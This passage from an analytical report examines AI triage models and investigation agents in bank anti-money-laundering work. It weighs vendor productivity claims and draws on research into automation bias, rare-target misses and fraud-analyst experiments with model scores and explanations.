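The consulting firm McKinsey published two sets of figures in October 2026. They are less dramatic than FIS's, and some come from completed work. But McKinsey helps banks install these systems, so it has a commercial interest in the results, and it does not name the banks behind most of its figures.

McKinsey estimates that AI agents could reduce human effort in transaction monitoring by 30 to 50%, and says it has seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, according to The Tribune's *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*. CafeF's *McKinsey* (2026), a Vietnamese news report on a different McKinsey study, reports that productivity roughly doubled in projects where the firm took part, mostly at European banks in 2025 and 2026, with quality at least as good as before. An earlier McKinsey article, *How agentic AI can change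 the way banks fight financial crime*, put the productivity gain at only 15 to 20% when banks used AI to assist investigators rather than to handle whole investigations.

Sellers and consultants express these gains in different units, so it helps to apply each one to the same 30-minute review.

| Claim | Basis | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey: AI assists investigators, productivity up 15 to 20% | Consultancy's estimate | 25 to 26 |
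| McKinsey: agents cut human processing time by more than 40% | Consultancy's account of client banks | Under 18 |
| McKinsey: productivity doubled | Consultancy's own projects | 15 |
| Genpact: handling time down by up to 80% | Vendor's expectation | 6 or more |
| FIS: first-level review time down by more than 90% | Bank's projection | Under 3 |

Claims based on experience put the analyst's review time at about 15 minutes or more, while projections put it at a few minutes. Banks may close some of that gap as the agents improve. For now, a bank that plans its staffing around the projections assumes a much shorter human review than McKinsey says its clients have achieved.

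McKinsey also found that agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when it checked both against a set list. This helps auditors, who need to see what the bank considered. But completeness is easier for software to achieve than sound judgement. CafeF reports that AI did worse on evaluations that required judgement, such as deciding whether behaviour was reasonable or whether a damaging news story was about the right person. An agent could list all the restaurant owner's deposits correctly and still be wrong about whether a restaurant of that size takes in so much cash.

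Agents can also give different answers to the same question. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* reports that consistency across repeated runs ranged from 72 to 100% in published evaluations, so at the low end about one run in four gave a different answer. One bank testing its customer onboarding process set minimums of 70% for consistency and 80% for accuracy. An analyst who sees only one run cannot tell whether the next would have recommended the opposite.

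The cost figures suggest that banks will look for further savings in human oversight. In banking customer service, McKinsey attributes 70 to 75% of an agent's variable cost per task to human oversight and only 20 to 25% to running the language model. Alert review may have different proportions, but if people are the main expense there too, cheaper models will save little. McKinsey lists checking a sample of outputs instead of every one as a possible saving, but warns that this needs careful thought in regulated work. It also suggests that 30 to 50% of the agents in a network may need to do quality assurance and keep decisions traceable, in which case software would do much of the checking before a person saw anything.

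### How the analyst's work changes

With an agent like FIS's, the analyst who gets the restaurant owner's alert opens a finished summary instead of assembling his history herself. The summary compares the deposits with his usual pattern and recommends closing the alert. Her job is to read it, follow some of the links and confirm or reject the recommendation. McKinsey describes the same division of labour, in which agents collect and analyse data and draft the report, while people assess the findings, fill gaps in the information and remain responsible for the decision. Hans-Georg Beyer, a senior risk officer at Commerzbank, told McKinsey that at his bank "all judgments remain with our team".

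Not all banks have adopted this new routine yet. The HKMA says that a majority of Hong Kong banks reported using AI in risk or compliance, but that only a few said it supported decisions as well as making the workflow more efficient. Typical uses are summarising cases, triaging alerts and drafting narratives. Analysts at banks that use AI only for efficiency have less to write, but still make most of their decisions as they did before.

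The mix of alerts also changes. If HSBC's figures are right, an analyst who reviews 100 alerts there sees several times as many suspicious ones as before. That could be better practice than closing false alarms, and May says the bank's teams now spend more of their time on genuinely suspicious cases. This is a serious argument against the idea that automation must weaken analysts' skill. It applies less well to AI agents, because an analyst who receives a difficult case with a drafted conclusion gets less practice at reaching one.

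Headlines about junior posts overstate the evidence. WorkFusion, which sells AI agents for compliance, argues in FinTech Global's *How AI is reshaping financial crime compliance work* that agents can now do the core of first-level work and much of second-level work. It says the entry-level posts where future investigators used to start are "becoming obsolete", and it expects banks to hire people to supervise the software instead. WorkFusion provides no staffing data to support these claims and would benefit commercially if banks accepted them.

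News reports describe cuts or planned cuts across banking as a whole, and their figures are not specific to compliance. In The Straits Times' *Banks lay groundwork for mass workforce cuts as AI takes hold*, McKinsey partner Debasish Patnaik says that banks are cutting their intakes of junior analysts by as much as two-thirds. His figure covers junior bankers generally, many of whom never review an alert. The Business Times' *Bank CEOs’ AI obsession collides with warning from watchdogs* reports that HSBC is considering around 20,000 job cuts on the assumption that AI will shrink its middle and back offices, and that Standard Chartered plans to eliminate more than 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030.

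Morgan Stanley forecasts that 35 European lenders with about 2.12 million staff could cut a tenth of those jobs, about 212,000, by 2030. According to The Irish Times' *AI is forecast to ‘put 200,000 European banking jobs at risk’* (2026), Morgan Stanley's analysts expect most of the cuts in central services, which include compliance and risk management. The forecast combines the effects of AI with those of branch closures.

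Some senior people in the industry see the problem such cuts could create. Patnaik calls banking "an apprenticeship business" and says that banks can't get senior judgement by hiring from outside, so he expects graduate intakes to shrink but not disappear. Conor Hillery, a co-chief executive of JPMorgan Chase's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, worries that people will "lose an understanding of the basics". His examples are financial, such as building cash flow models, but first-level review serves the same purpose in compliance, because future investigators see enough ordinary customers there to recognise an unusual one.

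### Measures the banks leave out

The published accounts of the systems at HSBC, the other Hong Kong banks, Starling and Amalgamated contain no estimate of how much suspicious activity each system misses. HSBC's detection figures are totals, which can rise even if the new model misses customers the old rules would have caught. Suppose the rules caught 500 suspicious customers in a year and the new model catches 1,000, of whom the rules would have caught only 400. Detection has doubled, but the bank now misses 100 customers it would have found before. If those 100 share a method, criminals who use it are now less likely to be caught.

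A bank could find such losses by running both systems side by side for a few months and investigating everyone whom either one flagged. Bank A may well have done something similar, since it had to show several regulators that the new system would detect risk at least as well as the old one, but the HKMA's case study doesn't include the results. This comparison wouldn't reveal criminals whom both systems missed, so the bank would also need below-threshold sampling.

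The same accounts also give no override rates. FIS's customers, at least, could easily calculate them, because the agent's log records both its recommendation and the analyst's final decision. A bank could publish how often the two differ and how long analysts spent before agreeing. It could also have a second team review some of the confirmed closures, without seeing the recommendation, to find out whether a low override rate reflected a good agent or inattentive analysts.

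These accounts also don't report how well analysts perform without the system. To measure this, a bank would give analysts a set of alerts with no score or draft, compare their decisions with those of a panel of experts, and repeat the exercise with similar alerts a year or two later. McKinsey's checklist results measure the documents that agents and analysts produced, not whether an analyst can still judge a case alone. A bank needs to run the first test before the software changes how its analysts work. Amalgamated was still deploying its agent in October 2026, so it had little time left to get that baseline.

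## Why checking a triage system differs from reviewing alerts

Psychologists who study automation have argued since the 1980s that overseeing an automated system can be harder than doing the work it replaces. Confirming an agent's case closures may therefore be harder than investigating alerts, even though it seems easier because the evidence is already on the analyst's screen. The psychologists' evidence comes mostly from control rooms, cockpits and laboratory search tasks, so some of it applies to compliance alerts better than the rest.

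### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about operators of automated industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operators must also watch the system and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge argues that people recall knowledge more efficiently the more often they use it, and that working knowledge of a process develops "only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". An experienced operator who has only monitored for a long time may therefore have become inexperienced. Operators also take over when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Classroom teaching can't replace practice, because people forget most of what they never apply. Bainbridge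 reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would lack those skills.

Watching the system is difficult too. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. One traditional remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Analysts who must confirm every closure could likewise do so without noticing what they are confirming.

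A further problem arises when the computer makes better decisions than the person checking it. It can use more factors than she can follow, so she can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". No analyst could check a score by working through the 1,100 or so features in DNB's model. She can only ask whether closing the restaurant's alert seems reasonable, and it will, even if the owner is laundering money, as long as the cover story is good.

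A plant operator may have seconds to act, whereas an alert stays on the screen until the analyst has finished with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between older attention experiments, which used fleeting signals, and medical screening, where the image remains in view. The half-hour limit therefore may not apply to alerts.

Bainbridge also accepts that operators who deal with frequent alarms get plenty of practice in their normal work. Analysts working through a queue ordered by a model get this practice too, since they still investigate alerts all day. Her argument applies more strongly to investigation agents, since she warns that someone who follows a computer's advice gets no practice thinking the problem through.

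### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking a system less carefully than its error rate warrants. It overlaps with automation bias, which can lead to two kinds of error. An analyst makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong recommendation, for example by confirming that the restaurant's alert is harmless when it isn't. She makes an error of omission if she fails to look into a customer because the system gave no warning.

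Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and explained both in terms of attention. They found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Many analysts who work with an agent will be in this situation, because confirming its proposed closures will leave them less time to decide difficult cases.

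Complacency can also be a sensible response to experience. In the 10,000-alert example, 0.65% of the shelved alerts were suspicious. A reviewer who spent 20 minutes on each shelved alert would need about 51 hours, on average, to find a suspicious one. After a few weeks she would have good reason to speed up, because even if she approved every shelved alert without reading it, she would be right more than 99% of the time. If the bank improved its model so that it shelved half as many suspicious alerts, she would need about 100 hours to find one, and checking would seem even less worthwhile.

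According to slides published by NASA, a higher degree of automation brings greater benefits when it works and greater problems when it fails, but transparency can reduce the problems by helping people follow what the system is doing. Agents that cite their evidence offer some transparency, but in the tests by Torres and colleagues, the cited evidence did not always determine the recommendation.

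Careful checking also adds work. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer too. An analyst who fully reinvestigates each alert before confirming the agent's answer avoids complacency but saves little or no time.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, reported this effect and pointed to searches for knives in luggage and tumours in mammograms. When the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and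 *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes it as stubborn.

Triage makes suspicious alerts more common in the analysts' queue and rarer among the alerts it shelves. In the 10,000-alert example, the suspicious share of the analysts' queue rises from 5% to 19%, which should help the analysts. For anyone who checks the shelved alerts, the share falls to 0.65%. That is 6.5 per 1,000, not far above the three or four cancers per 1,000 women in breast screening.

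Particular types of crime are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports on a security-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the 50 suspicious alerts on the shelved pile came from five schemes, ten from each, then each scheme would account for 0.13% of the pile, which is in the range where players missed most of the items.

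A reviewer who misses more alerts hasn't necessarily become worse at recognising crime. Signal detection theory separates two things that affect her decisions. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she can tell suspicious alerts from innocent ones. The criterion, written c, is how much suspicion she requires before she escalates. If H is the share of suspicious alerts she escalates and F the share of innocent ones, then

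d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With d′ = 2 and c = 0, she escalates 84% of suspicious alerts and 16% of innocent ones. If c rises to 1, she escalates only 50% of the suspicious alerts and 2% of the innocent ones, although she can tell them apart as well as before.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target (a standardised difference of 1.8) but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The 1.8 may be too high, because smaller studies tended to find larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. Few of the studies tested targets rarer than 1%, so there is little evidence for conditions like those in the shelved pile.

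However, the shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right, and analysts seldom learn this. In some experiments where people classified items one at a time without feedback, the effect reversed, and people widened their idea of what belonged in a category as it became rarer. Reading a customer's file and deciding whether it looks suspicious is more like those classification tasks than like looking for a knife in a suitcase. A person checking shelved alerts might therefore become too suspicious and escalate harmless ones.

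But Caruso and colleagues think feedback works largely by teaching people that targets are rare, and the person checking the shelved pile already knows that the model rated these alerts low-risk. Boredom could also cause misses without any feedback. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of searches. They gave no feedback, but after a quarter of the searches they asked whether the person's mind had wandered. People still missed more of the rare targets, and in most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference. Misses therefore seem more likely than excessive suspicion on the shelved pile, but nobody can be confident of this until someone tests it with alerts.

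### Losing sight of ordinary customers

Analysts learn what ordinary customers look like partly from false alerts. *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019), a master's project on computer security alerts, suggests that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms because this "reinforces what normal activity looks like". That opinion is based partly on personal experience, but it is plausible for banking too.

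After triage, most of the alerts an analyst reviews still concern innocent customers. Suppose she reviews 2,000 alerts a year, of which 1,900 concern innocent customers before triage. With the model from the 10,000-alert example, about 1,620 still do, as long as her workload stays the same. The type of innocent customer changes more. The model has removed the ones who look most ordinary, so she sees mainly those whose behaviour resembles crime. Over time she may come to think of large, irregular cash deposits as typical of restaurants, or forget how a quiet account looks. This would matter most when she had to check the shelved alerts, because almost all of them concern the kind of customer she no longer sees.

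### The case that triage improves skill

Bainbridge assumes that people who do the work by hand stay good at it, but this may not be true of alert review. She says that knowledge requires both use and feedback, and analysts get little feedback, so closing a thousand alerts about house sales and inheritances may mostly teach them to close alerts quickly. The lack of feedback may be why the experienced professionals in the study that Goldar and colleagues cite did no better than novices.

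Manual reviewers also get bored and tired. Most of the experiments on rare targets used rates of 2 to 5%, and a queue in which 5% of alerts are suspicious falls within that range. When an analyst reads about her fortieth busy restaurant of the week, her mind is likely to wander, with or without a triage model. It would be unfair to compare the person checking an AI system with an imaginary analyst who gives each alert her full attention.

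The closest experiment to alert triage comes from computer security. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, recruited 52 people at a university, many of them from computing courses, to play junior security analysts. Each alert concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. The participants decided whether to escalate it or dismiss it as harmless, for instance because the user was using a virtual private network. Each participant saw 50 alerts, of which half were false in one group and 43 (86%) were false in the other. Nobody received feedback during the main task.

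The group with more false alerts took about 40% longer. Its median precision was 33%, compared with 80% for the other group. The share of real threats that participants caught did not differ by a statistically significant amount, but with only seven real threats in the noisier queue, the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

The gap in precision is weaker support for triage than it looks, because most of it probably comes from the larger share of false alarms in the noisier queue. If people in both groups escalate 80% of real threats and 20% of false alarms, their precision will be 80% in the balanced queue and 39% in the noisier one. In the experiment, both groups made the right decision on about three-quarters of the alerts. The experiment is better evidence that false alarms slow people down than that they impair judgement.

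Layman and Roden also describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues that bears more directly on learning. Some participants trained on a set of security alerts in which 52% were real threats, and others on a set in which 12% were. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32% were real. The group trained on the 52% set caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. If this holds for compliance, analysts who work on a triaged queue could become better at judging cases unaided. But 81% of the alerts in the triaged queue in the 10,000-alert example are still false, so the benefit might be smaller than in the experiment.

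The 2,550 hours the bank saves in that example could also help. If the bank gave analysts half of that time, they could spend about 53 minutes on each remaining alert instead of 20. That would be enough to trace where the restaurant's money goes or compare the restaurant with similar businesses, and analysts would learn more from each case. But the bank would have to choose to use the time this way, and FIS and Genpact assume much shorter reviews in their projections.

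This is a good case for models that filter the queue but a weaker one for agents that also draft the conclusion, and it concerns only unaided judgement.

### Predictions

A bank could test these arguments by giving analysts alerts that experts have already judged, either as an unaided exercise or mixed into ordinary work. The theories make the following predictions:

1. Reviewers will miss more suspicious alerts when the bank places them among shelved alerts than when it places the same ones in the main queue. If rarity has only raised their threshold, they will also escalate fewer innocent alerts, and d′ will stay the same. If they escalate more of both kinds, the reversal found in classification tasks applies instead.
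2. When the system is wrong, analysts who start from an agent's recommendation will catch fewer of its errors than analysts who see the same alerts in a ranked queue. The gap will widen as their other work increases.
3. After a year or two with an agent, analysts will have a lower d′ on unaided cases than they had before, while similar analysts without one will not. The loss should be smaller if they regularly investigate some alerts alone, since *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reports that returning control to people at intervals can prevent complacency.
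4. Analysts hired after the agent arrived will do worse unaided than earlier recruits did after the same length of service. A comparison with today's veterans would not be enough, because veterans have more experience of every kind.
5. Analysts who have worked only on a filtered queue will be worse at recognising ordinary customers in a random sample of unfiltered alerts.
6. If the case for triage is right, analysts with a filtered queue and no drafted conclusions will improve on unaided tests more than analysts who still review everything. The improvement should be largest where the bank lets them spend the saved time on harder cases.

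## Experiments with analysts who see a model's score

Two experiments come closest to testing these predictions. In both, professional fraud analysts reviewed real card payments with and without a model's score. The score made the analysts faster both times. Their accuracy fell in the 2021 experiment and rose in the 2022 one, and they didn't catch significantly more fraud in either. Explaining the score did little to improve their decisions.

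Card fraud is easier to study than money laundering because the cardholder usually disputes a fraudulent charge. The researchers were therefore more certain about which payments were fraudulent than a bank is about its closed alerts.

### The 2021 experiment

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, used payments to an online retailer that was already running a fraud model. People review only the payments whose scores fall in a middle band, where the model is least sure. Three experienced analysts accepted or declined 1,300 such payments from November 2019. The researchers chose the sample so that half were fraudulent.

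All three analysts went through the same stages in the same order. They judged 200 payments from the payment details and history alone, then 200 with the model's score added, then 900 with the score and an explanation. All three reviewed about an eighth of the payments so that the researchers could measure agreement, and they split the rest equally.

Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers compared three common methods for calculating these contributions. LIME makes many small changes to a payment and fits a simple formula to the resulting scores. TreeInterpreter follows the payment through each decision tree and adds up how far each question moved the score. SHAP averages a feature's effect over different combinations of the other features.

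| What analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Fraud caught (recall) | Legitimate payments declined | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |

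The score cut decision time by a quarter, but accuracy fell by 11 percentage points, to about chance level. The paper charts its 90% confidence intervals without printing the limits. Calculated from the sample sizes, the intervals for accuracy are 56 to 68% without the score and 45 to 57% with it. The difference has a p-value of 0.08, so it is significant only at the lenient 10% level the researchers chose. The changes in recall and in legitimate payments that were declined were not significant separately.

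The analysts also agreed with one another less often when they saw the score. On the shared payments, pairs of analysts made the same decision 77% of the time without the score and 63% with it. The latter is about what chance would produce given how often they accepted payments. But each of these stages had only about 25 shared payments, and Jesus and colleagues think this may explain much of the drop.

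They suggest the score lowered accuracy because the model was unsure about all these payments. A score from the middle of the scale gives an analyst very little information, but she may still treat it as a hint. The explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy, though none of the three led to significantly different accuracy from the score alone.

### The 2022 experiment

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, used the same retailer and the same three analysts but made the task more like the analysts' ordinary work. Fraud made up 15% of the payments, its true share in the middle band. Analysts could accept a payment, decline it, or escalate it to a senior colleague. Each of the seven conditions had 500 payments, and no analyst saw a payment she had reviewed before.

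Two of the conditions were placebos. In one, the "explanation" listed features picked at random. In the other, it listed facts unrelated to fraud, such as the second at which the customer paid or the last two digits of the card number. If these worked as well as real explanations, any benefit of the real ones could not come from their content.

The researchers also introduced a cost-weighted measure, percent dollar regret, because a merchant loses more from some mistakes than from others. With the values they chose after studying the data and consulting the analysts, it works out as

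PDR = (0.8 × value of legitimate payments declined + 3 × value of frauds accepted) ÷ (4 × value of all legitimate payments).

A legitimate $100 payment counts as $400, the sale plus $300 of expected future business. Declining it costs $80, because the merchant has a 50% chance of losing the $100 sale and a 10% chance of losing the $300 of future business. Accepting a fraudulent $100 payment costs $300 in lost goods, fees and longer-term risks. A missed fraud is therefore 3.75 times as costly as a wrongly declined payment of the same size. A lower PDR is better.

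| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Recall | Legitimate declined | Accepted | Escalated | Seconds | PDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 71.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 | 9.5 |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 80.8% | 2.2% | 51.3 | 8.9 |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 83.1% | 3.2% | 67.3 | 9.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 81.7% | 2.8% | 65.6 | 10.0 |
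| With LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 85.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 | 11.6 |
| With random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 85.5% | 1.2% | 56.3 | 9.0 |
| With irrelevant features | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 85.8% | 1.6% | 62.2 | 9.7 |

This time the score raised accuracy by 5.6 points (p = 0.03). The paper again shows its 90% intervals only on charts, but the sample sizes imply a gain of 1 to 10 points. Nearly all of the improvement came from declining fewer legitimate payments. The analysts caught about 36 of roughly 75 frauds without the score and 37 with it.

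The score may still have changed recall. With so few frauds, the 90% interval for the difference runs from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 14. The experiment could easily have missed a 10-point fall in recall, which a bank would want to know about.

Accuracy is also a poor guide when fraud is rare. An analyst who accepted every payment would have been right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts in any condition. Her PDR would have been about 13 if the frauds and legitimate payments had the same average value, which is worse than any figure in the table. The real analysts' PDR was only slightly better with the model's score (8.9, compared with 9.5 without it), and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers tried many other values for the costs and never found a significant difference between conditions.

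Most of the time saving came from fewer escalations. Mean time per payment fell by 28 seconds (a 90% interval of roughly 14 to 42, calculated from the p-value), but the researchers had added 600 seconds for each escalation to represent the senior colleague's work. Escalations fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds. The analysts' own time per payment fell only from about 44 seconds to 38.

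So most of the saving came from analysts asking for fewer second opinions. Those who saw the score said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time, up from 12%, yet they caught about the same share of fraud. In a bank, an analyst who escalates less because she is reassured by a score saves an investigator's time, but if the score is wrong, nobody else will check the alert and catch the error.

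### Why the results differ

Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that accuracy means something different when half the payments are fraudulent, and that analysts who are used to a lower fraud rate may decide badly on such a sample. Both points are reasonable, but neither fully explains why the score changed accuracy in opposite directions.

Accuracy can be recalculated for any mix of payments from recall and the share of legitimate payments declined. If 15% of the 2021 payments had been fraudulent, and the analysts had made errors at the same rates, accuracy would have been 77% without the score and 72% with it. If half the 2022 payments had been fraudulent, accuracy would have risen from 65% without the score to 69% with it. In both experiments, the score changes accuracy in the same direction as it did with the actual mix. In 2021, the analysts declined only about a quarter of a sample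 that was half fraudulent. The unusual mix could explain why they missed so much fraud, but not why they missed more once they had the score.

Chance could explain much of the difference between the 2021 and 2022 results. The 5-point fall in 2021, recalculated at a realistic fraud rate, has a 90% interval from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 3, so the 2021 data are compatible with a slight benefit. By 2022 the analysts had also used the score and the explanations on more than a thousand payments in the earlier experiment, and may have learned how much weight to give a score in the middle band.

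The 2022 result deserves more weight because it comes from larger samples and a realistic task. It suggests that a score can help experienced analysts dismiss innocent payments faster, but offers no evidence that it helps them find more crime.

### What three analysts and a fixed order can establish

In both experiments the analysts saw data first, then scores, then explanations. Any change between stages could therefore come from practice, tiredness or a better sense of how common fraud was, as well as from the new information. The researchers randomly assigned payments to stages, which made the payments comparable, but the analysts were still further into the experiment at each stage.

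The 2022 figures show signs of such a drift. The share of payments the analysts accepted rose from 72% in the first condition to 86% in the last. Recall was about 49% in the two conditions without explanations and between 30% and 41% in the five with them, including the placebos. The paper calls the placebo results very similar to the others, which is true of accuracy and PDR. But recall was 19 points lower with irrelevant features than with the score alone, with a 90% interval of roughly 7 to 32 points if each condition contained about 75 frauds. This difference was the largest among many possible comparisons, so it may overstate the real effect.

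Perhaps any extra panel on the screen distracts analysts from the evidence. Or perhaps the analysts had come to expect little fraud by then and had to be more suspicious before declining a payment, as people do when searching for rare targets. The design can't separate these explanations. Giving each analyst the conditions in a different order would have helped, but three analysts are too few to separate them conclusively across seven conditions.

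The finding that explanations slow analysts down is less affected by this problem, because practice should have made them faster. After adjustment for differences between the analysts, SHAP added about 16 seconds to the average decision and TreeInterpreter about 14, though tiredness could have contributed. The analysts were faster with random features near the end than with SHAP earlier, but this was because they escalated less. Without the 600 seconds for each escalation, they spent about 49 seconds on a payment with random features and 48 with SHAP. This weakens Amarasinghe and colleagues' suggestion that the analysts learned to ignore explanations.

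The experiment included all three analysts the partner organisation had for this task, and five hundred decisions in each condition give a fair picture of how they worked. The results can't show how a new recruit would respond, or whether a team of thirty would behave the same way. The analysts also received no feedback during the experiment, whereas in their normal jobs they regularly hear about their mistakes. This could matter, because *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) found that changing the mix of examples in the feedback reduced how often people missed rare cases in medical images.

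### Whether explanations help

The analysts liked having explanations. In 2022 they were sure of their decisions 36% of the time with LIME, compared with 24% with the score alone, and they rated the information better. But neither their accuracy nor their PDR improved significantly. Their confidence fell with the placebo explanations, so they could tell something was wrong with them, but they didn't escalate more payments as a result.

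Interviews after the experiment showed that the three analysts treated the explanations differently. One looked at them for pointers and gave them more thought if they kept matching the analyst's own experience. Another stopped using them when they made no sense, and got faster. The third read and checked each one. All three wanted explanations they could easily verify against the rest of the data or their team's past decisions.

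The three methods often disagreed about the same score, which was good reason to be wary of their explanations. In the 2021 experiment, LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their features, or between one and two of the six. LIME also listed the same feature in nearly 90% of its explanations. An analyst reviewing the restaurant owner's deposits could get quite different explanations for his high score, depending on which method the bank had bought.

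Research outside finance has produced broadly similar results. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes several studies in which explanations led people to accept wrong predictions without checking them. But it also describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which explanations reduced this over-reliance when they were easy to understand. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of being wrong. If so, a link to the four deposits that triggered the alert may help the analyst, while a list of abstract features may take her too much effort to use.

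More explanation can also improve the average result while making errors harder to catch. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was wrong on a quarter of the trials. When shown only the overall advice, people followed 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With the fullest version, which broke the advice into parts and explained it in words, people were more likely to agree whether the AI was right or wrong. They followed 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. Because most of the advice was right, the share of trials handled correctly still rose from 61.8% to 66.9%.

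A bank that tracked only overall accuracy would see that as progress. The override rate would also be misleading. Across the whole experiment, people overrode 30.5% of the advice, but about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

Evidence on the written rationales that language models produce for compliance staff is mostly opinion. Three analysts at OCBC told Zhang and colleagues that the narratives reduced the mental effort of triage and drew attention to warning signs they might not normally monitor. In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six investigators at a financial technology company scored AI-drafted suspicious activity reports at 70% for completeness and 61% for time saved. These ratings are useful to a designer, but the 2022 experiment shows how much analysts' confidence can rise without their decisions improving. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) found that when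 an agent departed from a fraud model's classification, its coherent justification created misplaced confidence and did not indicate better judgement. The paper recommends studying people's reliance on a system's answer separately from their reliance on its explanation.

### Catching a wrong recommendation

Neither fraud experiment separately reports how analysts performed when the score was misleading. The scores also did not amount to recommendations, because they all came from the uncertain middle band. An agent that advises closing an alert and gives its reasons is more persuasive than a mid-range score. The best evidence on how people respond to wrong advice of that kind comes from medicine.

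The starkest result comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. A system that is wrong on 30% of cases ought to be easier to distrust than a good triage model, but the ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the readers less wary.

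Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI markings, some of which marked aneurysms that weren't there. On the scans with these false findings, inexperienced readers judged 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers judged 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. The AI's errors were all false alarms, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts would have noticed an aneurysm that the AI had missed, which is the equivalent of a suspicious compliance alert that an agent recommends closing.

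Other effects are much smaller. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a study of people reading X-rays, found that wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. If the overall figures applied to a system that was right 90% of the time, the average reader would be much more accurate with feedback than without it. Accuracy would drop only on the cases the system got wrong, but banks keep human reviewers to catch those cases.

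Reviewers can also err by rejecting good advice. *RareLens* (2026) tested a language-model system that screens patients for rare diseases on 1,287 cases, of which 371 were rare. Physicians alone caught 37% of the rare cases, physicians with the system's help 57%, and the system alone 78%. With its help, physicians corrected about half of their screening errors but changed about 7% of their correct decisions to wrong ones. Overall accuracy was similar in all three groups, so the system alone must have raised more false alarms, but the physicians still passed over many rare cases that it had recognised.

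That gain in recall contrasts with the flat result in the 2022 fraud experiment. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model picked up the same signals as the analysts and so gave them no new information. A system that recognises diseases most physicians seldom see has more to add. By the same reasoning, a bank should expect more from a score that draws on linked accounts the analyst can't see than from one that summarises the file in front of her.

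Most of these experiments probably show reviewers at their most alert. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that adding cancers to a sample can make readers more vigilant, so the rate at which they correct errors may not apply to routine screening. Rare diseases made up 29% of the cases in the *RareLens* test, whereas only 0.65% of the shelved alerts in the 10,000-alert example are suspicious.

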